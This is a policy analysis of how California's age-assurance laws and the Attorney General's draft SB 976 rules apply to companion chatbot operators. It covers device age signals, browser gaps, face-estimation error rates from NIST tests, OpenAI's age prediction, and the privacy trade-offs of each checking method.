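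AB 1856 may also have created a gap for desktop programs. Under the 2025 Act, a developer was anyone who owned, maintained or controlled an app, and Kelley Drye read the Act as covering apps from outside the app stores. The amended definition refers to an app "in a covered application store", meaning a store that distributes other companies' apps. An operator that offers its chatbot program only on its own website might therefore fall outside the Act. It would still have to determine users' ages under Adam's Law, but without the device's signal.

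The largest gap for chatbots is the web browser, since a website receives no signal from a visitor who has never used the operator's app. Wicks tried to cover websites with AB 1856, which at first applied to any "online service, product, or feature". TechNet objected that websites had no uniform way to comply. The committee's April amendments would have made browsers pass the signal to websites that a law requires to verify ages, but the Senate removed that plan in July. Alajaji (2026), in *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*, welcomed the removal, citing speech, privacy and security.

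Browsers also pose a technical problem. As Educated Guesswork explains, an age limit on the whole app does not work because a browser opens both restricted and unrestricted material. A browser could in principle tell each website the user's age bracket, since it is itself an app and will receive the signal. But the Act's limits on sharing appear to forbid the browser's developer from passing the signal on, now that no provision requires it. An operator probably cannot solve this by making a private arrangement with a browser company.

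### A 15-year-old on an adult's tablet

Suppose a mother sets up a new tablet in August 2027 and enters her own birth date. Her 15-year-old daughter downloads a companion chatbot app on it and creates an account. The operator requests the signal, receives "18 and over" and gives the daughter an adult's settings. So far, the operator has followed the Digital Age Assurance Act.

A week later the daughter tells the chatbot that she is nervous about tenth grade. American tenth-graders are usually 15 or 16. The message is "internal" information because it is in the operator's own records. On its own it may not be clear and convincing, because the user could be a teacher, a parent writing about a child, or an adult inventing a story. "I'm in tenth grade and I turn 16 in March" would be much stronger evidence, especially alongside weeks of messages about homework. The Act does not specify how much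 evidence is enough.

The message also may not count if no employee has read it. The Act forbids a developer to "willfully disregard" convincing information that is available to it, which suggests that the developer need not search every conversation for clues. An operator whose software already flags likely minors would find it harder to plead ignorance. Operators that once had an incentive not to ask users their age therefore still have some incentive not to look for signs of it. Adam's Law counters this by requiring operators that admit children to publish their "methodology for identifying a user likely to be a child", according to the text on CalMatters.

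If the evidence is clear and convincing, the operator must treat the daughter as a child without prompting her to change the age on the tablet. A tenth grader could be in either the 13-to-15 bracket or the 16-to-17 bracket, but the child protections apply in both. The operator should choose the younger bracket, because the rules on the chatbot's memory are stricter for users under 16. An operator that bans minors must remove her access.

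If the evidence is too weak to override the device's signal, the user keeps the adult settings. Neither law appears to stop the operator from applying the child protections anyway, since Adam's Law lets operators give adults those protections. An operator could therefore act on weaker evidence and let adults who are misclassified appeal.

The operator's defence for the first week depends on whose tablet it is. If the mother is still the primary user, the signal was correct and the Act's clause on shared devices applies. If she has given the tablet to her daughter, the signal was erroneous and the operator needs the good-faith defence. That defence would probably fail for any period when the operator had convincing evidence of the daughter's age but kept treating her as an adult.

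## Determining age when there is no signal

An operator may be "unable to determine" a user's age from the device signal, for example when the user visits in a browser and has never used the operator's app. Section 21811(a)(2) of Adam's Law then requires the operator to "instead rely on the age determination" made under SB 976, the 2024 social media law. An operator that could have requested a signal but did not is presumably not "unable", so it probably cannot skip the signal and rely on SB 976.

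SB 976 restricts "addictive feeds" and notifications sent at night or during school hours. From 1 January 2027, a platform may provide these features only if it knows or has reasonably determined that the user is not a minor, or if it has a parent's consent. In May 2026, the California Department of Justice proposed rules on what makes a determination reasonable. The rules are not final, but they are the most detailed official guide to checking the ages of browser users.

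### A test written for social media

The legislature used almost the same fallback in AB 1709, which bars platforms from giving addictive features to users under 16. Newsom signed it on the same day as Adam's Law. The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026), defines an addictive feed as a service that selects or recommends "media generated or shared by users" based on information about the person viewing it. The fallback makes sense there because a platform with such a feed already has to determine ages under SB 976 and can reuse the result.

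Most companion chatbots generate their own replies and have no feed of other people's posts, so SB 976 does not apply to them and their operators have no existing age determination to "rely on". Read literally, the fallback would give these operators nothing to use. A court would more likely read it as requiring operators to make their own determination using SB 976's test, because Adam's Law would otherwise have no way to determine a browser user's age. No court has ruled on this.

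The test also checks only whether the user is an adult, while some child protections depend on a minor's age. For example, parents must be able to switch off access for a child under 16. A user who does not show that they are an adult could be 12, 17 or 40. The simplest safe course is to give that user the settings for a child under 16.

Failing the age check also restricts a chatbot user more than a social media user. On a social media platform, someone who fails or refuses the check loses the personalised feed and some notifications but can still read and post. The privacy group EPIC praised the proposed rules for this reason in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), arguing that age checks should control access to harmful features and never to a whole product. Under Adam's Law, the restrictions apply to the entire chatbot, and a service that excludes minors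 must turn the user away. A parent's consent does not replace the check, because the fallback cites only SB 976's clause on determining age.

It is also unclear which of the proposed rules apply to chatbots. The rules govern compliance with SB 976, but the clause that Adam's Law cites covers determinations "including pursuant to regulations promulgated by the Attorney General". The rules that define a reasonable determination therefore very likely apply. The argument is weaker for the rules on appeals and later reports, because they set out what a platform must do after it has made a determination. An operator can avoid this uncertainty by following the whole procedure.

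### Choosing a method and showing that it works

Under proposed section 560, an operator that already has actual knowledge that a user is an adult need not check. Otherwise section 561 requires one or more "commercially reasonable and technically feasible" methods of age assurance. Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026) lists the examples in the draft:

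- biological or behavioural signals, which would include an age estimate from a face or from how someone uses the service
- verified information other than age
- cryptographic techniques, some of which let users prove that they are adults without revealing anything else
- government-issued identification
- any method that satisfies ISO/IEC 27566, an international standard for age assurance systems

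Operators may use other methods. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which explains each proposed section, presents the reference to the international standard as a way to allow methods that do not exist yet.

Section 562 forbids operators from making government identification the only option for determining age. An operator that accepts driving licences must therefore offer at least one alternative, such as a face scan. Some adults have no government identification, and others do not want to give a company their home address or risk its exposure in a data breach. The Department also cited public comments that an identification requirement would have a discriminatory effect.

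Any method the operator chooses must be "reasonably effective" at identifying users under 18, perform with measurable consistency and produce numerical test results. The Department considered setting a minimum accuracy but decided against it, partly because the technology is changing quickly and a figure set now could soon fall below industry standards. This gives operators flexibility, but they cannot know in advance whether, for example, missing one minor in twenty is acceptable.

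The effectiveness measure that operators must report also leaves out adults wrongly classed as minors. It covers only how well a method identifies minors, so a method that classed everyone as a minor would score perfectly. Misclassified adults depend mainly on the appeals process.

The operator must publish these results in a report on its website. According to the California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the report must describe the methods, the data they use and how the operator collects the data, and explain why the data are reliable and the resulting determinations are reasonable. A further summary covers protection against fraud and poor-quality data, the test results, and how often the operator tests and audits each method. The proposed report would be considerably more demanding than Adam's Law itself, which requires only a "high-level description"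 of how an operator complies with its age rules.

CCIA (2026), a trade association of communications and technology companies, objected that publishing this information could show people how to defeat the checks. It wanted operators to keep the records privately and give them to the Attorney General on request. The objection is reasonable for how a system detects fakes, but publishing how many minors it identifies would not help a teenager get past it. The draft asks only for a summary of the safeguards, which should let operators leave out the most sensitive details.

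Section 565 requires reasonable measures against circumvention and a written protocol that accounts for new technology. An operator that scans faces must confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. It must also consider how users might hide that they are in California, and use any location data it already collects for other purposes, such as marketing. CCIA feared that this would push companies into tracking users' locations, and asked the Department to accept any reliable industry-standard safeguard.

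### What does not count as a determination

Section 563 lists determinations that the Department would consider unreasonable. The list is not exhaustive.

| What the operator relies on | The Department's objection |
|---|---|
| The user's own statement of being an adult | Minors can easily make a false statement |
| Terms of service that exclude minors | Minors can accept the terms, and millions of children under 13 use services that exclude them |
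| An online payment method open to minors | Paying does not show that the user is an adult |
| A biometric check without safeguards against photos, recordings or altered faces | Minors can easily defeat it |
| A method with other known weaknesses that the operator has not addressed | Poor-quality documents or images, or uneven error rates across demographic groups, can produce wrong results |
| A result that is unreasonable given everything the operator knows about the user | The operator would be ignoring signs that the user may be a minor |
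| An inconclusive result | The operator has not determined that the user is an adult |

The first three are unacceptable as the basis for a determination, but the rule on known weaknesses only requires the operator to take reasonable measures against them. For example, if a face-scanning system makes more mistakes for one ethnic group, the operator might correct an imbalance in the images used to train it. The wording on payments implies that a payment method closed to minors could be acceptable, although the Department did not name one.

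The rule about everything the operator knows is especially demanding for chatbots because users may mention school, parents or a birthday directly, whereas a social media company may have to infer age from the videos a user watches. The rule expressly includes inferences and information that the operator uses for marketing or selecting content. CCIA asked the Department to delete it, arguing that it would make companies combine data they keep apart for privacy and security. Like SB 243, the draft leaves open whether an unread chat log counts as knowledge.

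This rule also sets a lower bar than the one for overriding a device signal, which requires "clear and convincing" information. For example, a remark about starting tenth grade may be too weak to override a signal of "18 and over". But if the user is in a browser and a face scan has estimated an age of 19, the same remark could make it unreasonable to class the user as an adult.

### From an inconclusive result to an appeal

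Suppose a 22-year-old student opens a companion chatbot in a browser and asks for the adult version. The service admits minors and checks age with face scans, with identity documents as an alternative. The scan suggests an age between 16 and 24, so the result is inconclusive.

Under section 563(b), the operator may not assume the student is an adult when the result is inconclusive, so she gets the child protections for now. On an adults-only service, she would get no access. The Department included this rule partly because some other jurisdictions treat inconclusive results differently. A system that flags likely teenagers and treats everyone else as an adult would not satisfy the rule unless it had positively concluded that the others are adults.

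The operator can offer her the identity check straight away. If she has no document or does not want to show one, she can appeal under section 564, which covers inconclusive results as well as adults wrongly classed as minors. The operator must give her at least one way to submit more information. It must evaluate everything she sends, decide in good faith whether this provides a reasonable basis for changing the result, and send her a written decision with reasons. She gets the adult version if she wins.

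The draft sets no deadline for deciding appeals. EPIC asked for one, warning that operators might otherwise hire too few staff to handle them. It also asked the Department to make clear that an identity document cannot be the only evidence accepted on appeal. Section 562 bans identification as the "sole method of age assurance", but an operator could argue that offering a face scan first satisfies this rule. Young-looking adults without identification could then fail the scan and have no usable appeal.

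### Later information and other devices

An operator may also classify a minor as an adult and learn of the mistake later. Section 567 requires the operator to have a process for receiving and responding to reports or other information indicating that a user is a minor or has falsified an age or location. The operator must investigate and decide in good faith whether to change its determination. If it changes the determination, it must notify the user in writing and explain why.

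CCIA wanted this duty to apply only when a parent or guardian submits evidence that they have the right to supervise the account. It was concerned about spam and about people reporting others to silence them. The second concern is less serious for a private chatbot, where other users cannot see who is talking or what they write. Limiting the duty this way would also exclude reports from teachers and let the operator disregard what a child tells the chatbot.

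Once an operator determines that a user is a minor, section 566 requires it to apply that result to its website, its apps and every other point of access. A 15-year-old who fails a check in the browser should not get the adult version by opening the app. CCIA asked for the rule to apply only within the same account, so that companies would not have to link a person's separate accounts.

The rule does not require an operator to carry an adult result from one device to another. EPIC proposed carrying the result over so that adults would submit personal data less often. The draft does not appear to forbid this, and an operator with user accounts could do it voluntarily.

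The proposed rules do not explain how section 566 applies when the signal conflicts with another age check. A face scan on the website might class a user as a minor, while the user's phone sends "18 and over". Section 566 would require the operator to apply the minor result in the app, but the Digital Age Assurance Act makes the signal the primary indicator unless the operator has clear and convincing information against it. A face scan may not meet that standard. It is safer to keep the child protections in place and invite the user to appeal.

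### Why a typed age counts on a device but not on a website

A chatbot operator cannot rely on an adult's birth date that a 15-year-old types into its website. But if the same teenager enters that date while setting up a phone, the phone sends an "18 and over" signal, and the operator is treated as knowing that the user is an adult. The Department accepted the signal in section 560 and rejected self-declaration in section 563.

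The Department had little choice about accepting the signal, because it counts as actual knowledge and SB 976 exempts platforms with actual knowledge that a user is an adult. The legislature also intended this use. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the original bill, described the signal as something developers could rely on to comply with other California laws that require age verification.

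The best practical argument for the distinction is that a parent may enter the age when setting up a child's phone, long before the child wants to use a companion chatbot, and has less reason to lie. A website asks the child directly, when a false answer brings an immediate reward. One honest entry on the phone covers every app on it, without face scans or identity documents.

The best argument against the distinction is that it depends on a parent's involvement, which the Act assumes but does not check. The Department rejected self-declaration on websites because there are "few if any meaningful checks" against false answers. There are equally few when a teenager sets up a phone alone. An adult's signal also normally comes from an age the adult typed, so the operator accepts from the device the same kind of self-declaration it must reject on its website. The Department supported its rejection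 with research on children's use of online platforms but gave no comparable figures for ages entered during device setup.

The distinction can also burden an adult more than a minor. A 40-year-old who uses a browser may have to scan their face or show a document, while a 15-year-old whose phone is set to a false adult age passes without further checks. Operators may respond by steering people from their websites to their apps, where checks are cheaper and the law protects operators that rely in good faith on a wrong signal.

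On balance, the different treatment is justified for phones that parents set up, because those phones keep some children out of the "18 and over" group, but it is hard to justify for phones that teenagers set up themselves. The legislature could have reduced the problem by giving less weight to ages that no parent or document had confirmed, since Apple's system already passes on some information about how an age was confirmed.

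A signal for browsers would have narrowed the difference, but the Senate dropped it from AB 1856. The Electronic Frontier Foundation then withdrew its opposition to the bill in a letter of 15 July, *A.B. 1856* (2026). Removing the signal avoided one privacy risk but left chatbot operators with more intrusive ways of checking browser users' ages.

### The status of the rules and the changes people want

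SB 976 requires the Attorney General to adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The public comment period ended on 30 June 2026. In late November, the California Department of Justice was still reviewing comments on the proposed rules, according to its web page *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)*.

Two steps could delay the rules beyond the deadline. If the Department makes substantial changes related to the original proposal, it must allow at least 15 days for new comments. The state's Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days to review the rules. If the office took all 30, even rules submitted at the end of November would not be approved until January.

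Future of Privacy Forum (2026) and CCIA objected to the draft regulation's limit on reusing data from age checks. SB 976 lets a company use the data to comply with that law "or with another applicable law", but the draft omits those words. A company with both a social media feed and a chatbot could be unable to use one age check for both, even though Adam's Law directs it to rely on the determination made under SB 976. A statute prevails over a conflicting regulation, but restoring the words would save companies from having to argue that the two conflict.

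The Future of Privacy Forum, which did not endorse any particular method, also suggested a larger role for weak evidence. It agreed that self-declaration should not be enough on its own, but thought it could be one layer among several, particularly where the risk is low. It suggested that operators could use inferences to support a finding that someone is an adult, as well as to cast doubt on one. A chatbot operator might then ask for a face scan only when a user's stated age and conversations do not clearly point to adulthood.

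EPIC wanted operators to use what they already know before asking for more data. Under its proposal, an account more than ten years old would establish that the user is an adult. This would help established social networks more than chatbot companies, since ChatGPT opened to the public only in November 2022. A chatbot operator could still benefit if its users sign in with much older accounts from its other services, as Google's users often do.

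EPIC also asked the Department to require two alternatives to government identification, one of them cryptographic. It noted that the draft appears to let operators accept a user's claim to be a minor, and asked that earlier claims to be a minor count as actual knowledge. Operators can sensibly accept these claims while doubting users who say they are adults, because few adults have a reason to claim to be children on these services.

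CCIA's most far-reaching request was to hold platforms only to an actual-knowledge standard after 2026. It argued that anything stricter would effectively force them to verify everyone's age, which it considers harmful to privacy and unconstitutional. The Attorney General probably cannot grant this by regulation, because SB 976 requires a reasonable determination of age from 2027. An actual-knowledge standard for chatbots would also restore the advantage companies get from not asking users' ages, which Adam's Law was meant to remove.

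### Starting in January without final rules

The duty to determine ages probably applies even without final rules. SB 976's test covers reasonable determinations "including" those made under the regulations, which suggests that a determination can be reasonable without the regulations. An operator that chooses to determine ages would then have to judge for itself what is reasonable.

An operator could start by following the draft: offer a face scan with a check for a live person and at least one alternative, test their accuracy, keep records, and treat users with inconclusive results as minors. The draft is not binding, and local prosecutors who can enforce Adam's Law might disagree with it, but it would be difficult to portray an operator as careless for following the Attorney General's proposal. Relying on a typed birth date would be much riskier because the Department has firmly rejected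 it.

The operator can also reduce how many people it has to check. It could require browser users to log in and then use the age range it already has for those who also use its app. It could direct new users to the app, where their devices may send a signal. Some people would still need another check, particularly before July, while many older devices may have no age to send.

A third option is to give the child protections to every browser user whose age is unknown, and to check only those who ask for adult settings. Section 21811 does not expressly allow this combination. It requires an operator either to determine ages or to protect "all users", and a prosecutor could argue that this operator had done neither. The argument seems weak, because every user of unknown age would receive the protections. The Department's rule on inconclusive results also leaves some users with the protections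 and an unknown age, but no court or regulator has approved the combination.

The uncertainty is easier to manage because the child protections start in July. An operator could begin with a method based on the draft, record why it chose it, and adjust it if the final rules arrive before then. It should avoid signing a long contract with an age-assurance company unless the contract allows for rule changes.

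## How often age checks are wrong

An operator that estimates ages can mistake a minor for an adult and give them the adult version of the chatbot. It can also mistake an adult for a minor and apply the child protections or, on an adults-only service, deny them access. The Attorney General's draft rules set no minimum accuracy, so an operator has to look to published tests to see what is achievable.

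### Two errors and one threshold

Most face-scanning systems produce an estimated age, such as 21.4. The operator chooses a threshold and accepts anyone whose estimate reaches it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs large public tests of these systems. NIST calls it a false positive when a minor's estimate reaches the threshold, and a false negative when an adult's estimate falls short. A company whose system looks for minors may use the terms the other way round, so a published false positive rate could describe either error.

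Age estimates are often wrong by two or three years, so a threshold of 18 would let many 17-year-olds pass. Operators can leave a margin by asking everyone who appears younger than 25, for example, for more proof. NIST calls this policy Challenge-25. Raising the threshold to 28 would stop more minors, but it would also send more adults to the second check. To let fewer minors pass and also send fewer adults to the second check, an operator needs a better algorithm or more evidence about each user.

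### What NIST found about 17-year-olds

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) compared algorithms' age estimates with people's real ages, using about eleven million photographs from US government files. The photographs came from visa applications in Mexico, police mugshots, border crossings and interviews at immigration offices. The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms.

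The results below are for the immigration-office photographs. The figures for 17-year-olds give equal weight to both sexes and to six regions of birth, and those for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71.

| Algorithm | 17-year-olds passed, threshold 25 | 17-year-olds passed, threshold 28 | Adults sent to a second check, threshold 25 | Adults sent to a second check, threshold 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
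| Idemia (002) | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Regula (000) | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Yoti (003) | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Viante (000) | 37.3% | 9.5% | 3.6% | 10.5% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (001) | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |

Idemia's algorithm passed the fewest 17-year-olds at threshold 25, and the median algorithm passed about 8%. The choice of supplier therefore matters at least as much as the choice of threshold. Viante's algorithm at threshold 28 made both errors more often than Yoti's at threshold 25, so a reported threshold means little unless the operator also names the algorithm.

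People close to 18 are the hardest to classify because those just under and just over 18 look alike. A threshold of 25 keeps out most 17-year-olds, but it also stops most of the youngest adults. At that threshold, Yoti's algorithm passed 1.0% of 14-year-olds, 3.9% of 16-year-olds, 6.7% of 17-year-olds and 8.7% of 18-year-olds. More than nine in ten 18-year-olds would therefore have to prove their age another way, as would about three in four 20-year-olds.

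The adult column in the table therefore understates the burden on a chatbot with a young audience. Few 40-year-olds will need a second check, but most university students will.

Hanaoka and colleagues warn that an average error in years does not show how many people an algorithm judges to be much older than they are, which is the mistake that lets minors through. An operator comparing suppliers should ask for the share of 16- and 17-year-olds who pass at the threshold it plans to use.

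### Why results on a chatbot may be worse

The immigration-office photographs are easier to judge than most selfies. They usually have a white background, and the subjects took off their glasses first (NIST, 2026). Border officers took the border photographs with a webcam, often in poor light or with the subject's head turned. For people aged 18 to 24, the average error of Yoti's algorithm was 3.3 years on the immigration-office photographs and 4.3 years on the border photographs. Hanaoka and colleagues also found that more minors passed when the photographs were worse.

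The tests used stored photographs, so they did not measure what happens when a user can try again. Estimates for the same person can vary considerably within a minute. The researchers used a phone to film one of their team and ran the algorithms on each frame. The estimates changed as he talked, smiled and frowned, and tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses. A 17-year-old with unlimited attempts needs only one estimate above the threshold to pass, so an operator should limit retries or combine the results.

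The tests also did not cover make-up, disguises or attempts to fool the camera with a picture. An operator would need separate evidence on those, including tests of its check that a live person is on camera.

The technology continues to improve. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers NIST's report of 15 May 2026. A Dermalog algorithm had the lowest Challenge-25 false positive rate in that report, 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. An Entrust algorithm wrongly rejected 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men. The article does not give the ages or photographs these figures cover, so they do not show how much the best systems improved on the 2025 results for 17-year-olds.

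Critics sometimes overstate the errors. In a letter to California's Attorney General, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) cited NIST for false positive rates above 40% among 17-year-olds, but did not name a threshold. At a threshold of 25, only one of the 33 algorithms in NIST's August 2025 results exceeded 40%. Lower thresholds would produce higher rates, but the figure poorly describes what a careful operator would get from a good supplier.

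### Who gets the wrong result

NIST also compared error rates by sex and by region of birth, with region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. The next table shows the share of 17-year-olds who passed at a threshold of 25, again using immigration-office photographs.

| Born in | Sex | Yoti (003) | Regula (000) | Neurotechnology (000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | Girls | 11% | 7% | 39% |
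| East Africa | Boys | 1.2% | 0.3% | 76% |
| East Asia | Girls | 12% | 1.3% | 24% |
| East Asia | Boys | 2.0% | 0.2% | 36% |
| Eastern Europe | Girls | 5% | 2% | 12% |
| Eastern Europe | Boys | 0.6% | 0% | 6% |

Most algorithms passed more girls than boys, though Neurotechnology's did the opposite for two of these three regions. Some groups had small samples. Yoti's rate for girls born in East Africa, for example, is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, but that is too little to explain the gap of almost ten points between these girls and boys from the same region.

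An overall error rate can hide such gaps. A service that used Yoti's algorithm at this threshold might report that it stops more than nine in ten 17-year-olds, while missing about one in nine girls born in East Africa. Girls in this group would lose the child protections far more often than their male classmates. To correct uneven error rates, as the draft rules expect, an operator would need to measure each group separately.

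Average errors vary in a similar pattern. *FATE*, a set of conference slides (Hanaoka, 2025), gives average errors for people aged 14 to 30 that range from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. According to Biometric Update, the differences between groups were shrinking among the newest algorithms in 2026.

Australia tested age-assurance products before it barred under-16s from holding social media accounts. EFF's letter, which wrongly attributes the ban to the United Kingdom, cites an analysis of the trial's data by *The Guardian*. The newspaper found that age-estimation software was less accurate and slower for people with Indigenous or South-East Asian backgrounds. This agrees with NIST's finding that accuracy depends on the person being checked. The letter gives no error rates, and rates from the trial would not apply directly to an age limit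 of 18 because Australia's limit is 16.

TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, blocked more than 750,000 under-16 accounts in Australia. This early figure on the ban measures the scale of enforcement. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many of those account holders were really 16 or over, and how many younger children kept their accounts.

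Checking identity documents avoids guessing an age from a face, but it fails adults who have no documents. EFF cites research that about 15 million adult US citizens have no driving licence and about 2.6 million have no government photo identification. It also says that 18% of Black adults have no licence, and that disabled people and people on lower incomes are less likely to have a current one. Face scans don't work for all of these adults, because some systems cannot recognise faces with physical differences. An operator that offers only these two methods will treat some adults as minors even if neither method misjudges an age.

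### How often children give a false age

Evidence on false birth dates is much weaker than evidence on face scans. In its comments on the draft rules, the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) quotes a parent who described children getting round parental consent systems by "making up birthdays", taking their parents' identity documents from wallets and entering their own card or email details. One parent's experience cannot show how many children do this.

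This gap is serious because the device age signal normally relies on an age that someone typed in, and nobody can measure its error rate before California's system starts in January 2027. An operator could get an early indication of the error rate by inviting a sample of users the signal marks as adults to take a second check, although teenagers hiding their age would be the least likely to volunteer.

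### How OpenAI predicts age in ChatGPT

A chatbot company can also estimate age from the way people use its service. OpenAI began introducing such a system on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model bases its estimate on how long the account has existed, when the user is typically active, how usage changes over time and what age the user has stated. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about.

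None of these inputs establishes age on its own. A user who asks about quadratic equations at four o'clock every weekday may be a pupil, but could also be a maths tutor. Predictions should become more reliable as an account builds up history, so they are weakest when a child first starts using the chatbot.

OpenAI's stated policy is to "default to a safer experience" when it is not confident about a user's age or has incomplete information. This policy fits the Attorney General's draft rule on inconclusive results. Its effect depends on the confidence level OpenAI requires before treating someone as an adult, which the company has not given in its descriptions of the system.

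If the model later estimates that an adult account may belong to a minor, OpenAI moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens and sends the user an email and a prompt to verify their age. The user can keep the teen protections or verify their age through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the protections and stops predicting that user's age.

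In January OpenAI promised that adults wrongly classified as minors would always have a "fast, simple" way to correct the mistake. In late November, according to its help page, adults whom an updated prediction had reclassified could still verify their age at any time, but availability for others varied by account. A bug in the mobile apps was also showing the option to people who could not use it.

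When an account is wrongly given adult features, the teenager using it has to correct the mistake by selecting "I'm under 18" and verifying their age. OpenAI notifies linked parents that the protections will soon end, but parents cannot complete the check themselves and can only talk to their child about doing it. A 16-year-old who has just gained adult features has little reason to give them up, so this process will probably correct fewer mistakes than the one for adults.

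### How often OpenAI's predictions are wrong

On its help page, OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rates. The best-known figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report on the company's plans for an adult mode with erotic content. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, and ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would have passed as adults. Keegan repeats the 12% figure in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, but takes it from the same report, so it is not independent confirmation. OpenAI may have improved the system since.

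Even if the figure is right, the system could miss a much higher share of minors who lie about their age. Suppose that four in five minors give their true age at sign-up and get the teen version. If the system misses 12% of all minors, they must all come from the remaining fifth, so it misses 60% of that group. The meaning of the reported 12% therefore depends heavily on whether it includes minors who were honest about their age.

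The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, later tested ChatGPT before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, none of the test accounts registered with an adult age switched to the teen version over many days of repeated testing. The accounts stayed in the adult version even after testers told the chatbot they were 13 and it acknowledged this.

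The result does not give an error rate for real teenagers, who may log in at different hours and write about different things than researchers posing as 13-year-olds. OpenAI's model uses that behaviour to estimate age. But a plain statement of age should be among the strongest evidence in a conversation. Ignoring it fits poorly with a policy of defaulting to the safer version, and would be hard to defend under the draft rule that a determination must be reasonable given everything the operator knows.

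The system also puts some adults in the teen version, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported during the worldwide rollout. Complaints don't show how common this is, because adults who get the right version have no reason to post about it. But even a low error rate would affect many people, because ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. If about 900 million of them are adults, each percentage point of error would put nine million in the teen version.

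### What the errors mean for a million users

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 80,000 (8%) are minors. Its age-prediction system correctly flags 95% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors. The system would flag 76,000 minors and miss 4,000. It would also flag 46,000 adults, who would make up 38% of everyone flagged.

The adult share is so high because there are far more adults than minors. Five per cent of 920,000 adults is 46,000 people, while 95% of 80,000 minors is 76,000. The next table shows what might happen if the operator moved the threshold. All the percentages of minors and adults flagged are assumptions.

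| Setting | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 88% | 2% | 9,600 | 18,400 | 21% |
| Original | 95% | 5% | 4,000 | 46,000 | 38% |
| Stricter | 99% | 15% | 800 | 138,000 | 64% |

The stricter setting protects 3,200 more minors than the original but wrongly flags 92,000 more adults, about 29 for each extra minor protected. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the adult version could do to a child and how easily an adult can correct the mistake.

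The stricter setting is close to what NIST measured for a good face-scanning algorithm. With Yoti's algorithm at a threshold of 28, the operator would miss about 740 minors and send about 140,000 adults to a second check. At a threshold of 25, the operator would miss about 2,700 minors and send about 85,000 adults. These totals assume that minors are spread evenly across ages 14 to 17 and adults across ages 18 to 71. If a tenth of the adults were aged 18 to 20, that group would account for about 77,000 second checks at a threshold of 25.

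The share of flags that are wrong also depends on the proportion of users who are minors. On a service where only 2% are minors, the original setting would flag 19,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so 72% of the flags would be wrong even though the system was as accurate as before. A service with few children will therefore wrongly flag more adults for each child it finds, and needs an especially good correction process.

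The example also shows why a single accuracy figure is almost useless. The original setting classifies 95% of users correctly, but a system that treated every user as an adult would still classify 92% correctly while identifying no children.

The second check, a selfie or a document, also makes errors. If all 46,000 wrongly flagged adults took it and passed, the operator would have corrected all of those mistakes. But flagged minors can take it too. If 5% of the 76,000 flagged minors passed, another 3,800 minors would reach the adult version, raising the total from 4,000 to 7,800. An operator that tests only its first check could report about half the number of minors it misses.

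## What age checks cost users in privacy

How much privacy users lose in an age check depends more on the method than on how often it errs. Some methods reveal only an age bracket to the operator, while others require users to give an outside company a copy of an identity document. Errors also reduce privacy, because adults wrongly flagged as minors usually have to send more data to correct the mistake.

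### Who receives what

| Method | Who receives the data | How long they keep it | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device signal | The operating system's provider holds the birth date; the operator gets an age bracket | Usually as long as the account exists | Which accounts belong to children |
| Face scan on the user's own device | The operator gets only the result | The image need never leave the device | The result |
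| Face scan on a company's servers | An age-assurance company gets the image | Depends on the company; up to seven days in one test | Faces, possibly with account details |
| Identity document | An age-assurance company, and sometimes support staff | From moments to years | Name, address, birth date, document number and photograph |
| Behavioural prediction | The operator, which already has the activity data | As long as it keeps that data | A predicted age, alongside the user's conversations |
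| Cryptographic proof | The operator learns that the user is over 18 | The operator need keep only the result | The result |

The device signal tells a chatbot operator very little, but many other companies receive it too. The Digital Age Assurance Act requires app developers to request the signal, so the maker of a puzzle game learns that a player is between 13 and 15. A stolen list of children's accounts could help someone who wants to contact children. Tsukayama (2026), in *A.B. 1043’s Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone*, objects that no available age check perfectly protects private information, gives everyone access and handles sensitive data safely. That is true of the signal, but a leaked age bracket does much less damage than a leaked passport.

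The main privacy question with face scans is where the software runs. Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, announced in February 2026 that its partners must estimate ages entirely on the user's device, and its *Age Assurance Update FAQ* repeats this requirement. One partner, Persona, did not meet it, according to EFF's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that information users submitted in an earlier test involving Persona could be stored for up to seven days.

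This matters to ChatGPT users because OpenAI also uses Persona. AppleInsider's *Discord caves under pressure, won't verify user ages yet* reports that security researchers found exposed Persona code with detailed checks, including categories for screening people against watchlists. The code indicates what Persona's software can do, but doesn't establish that Discord or OpenAI ordered such screening for an age check.

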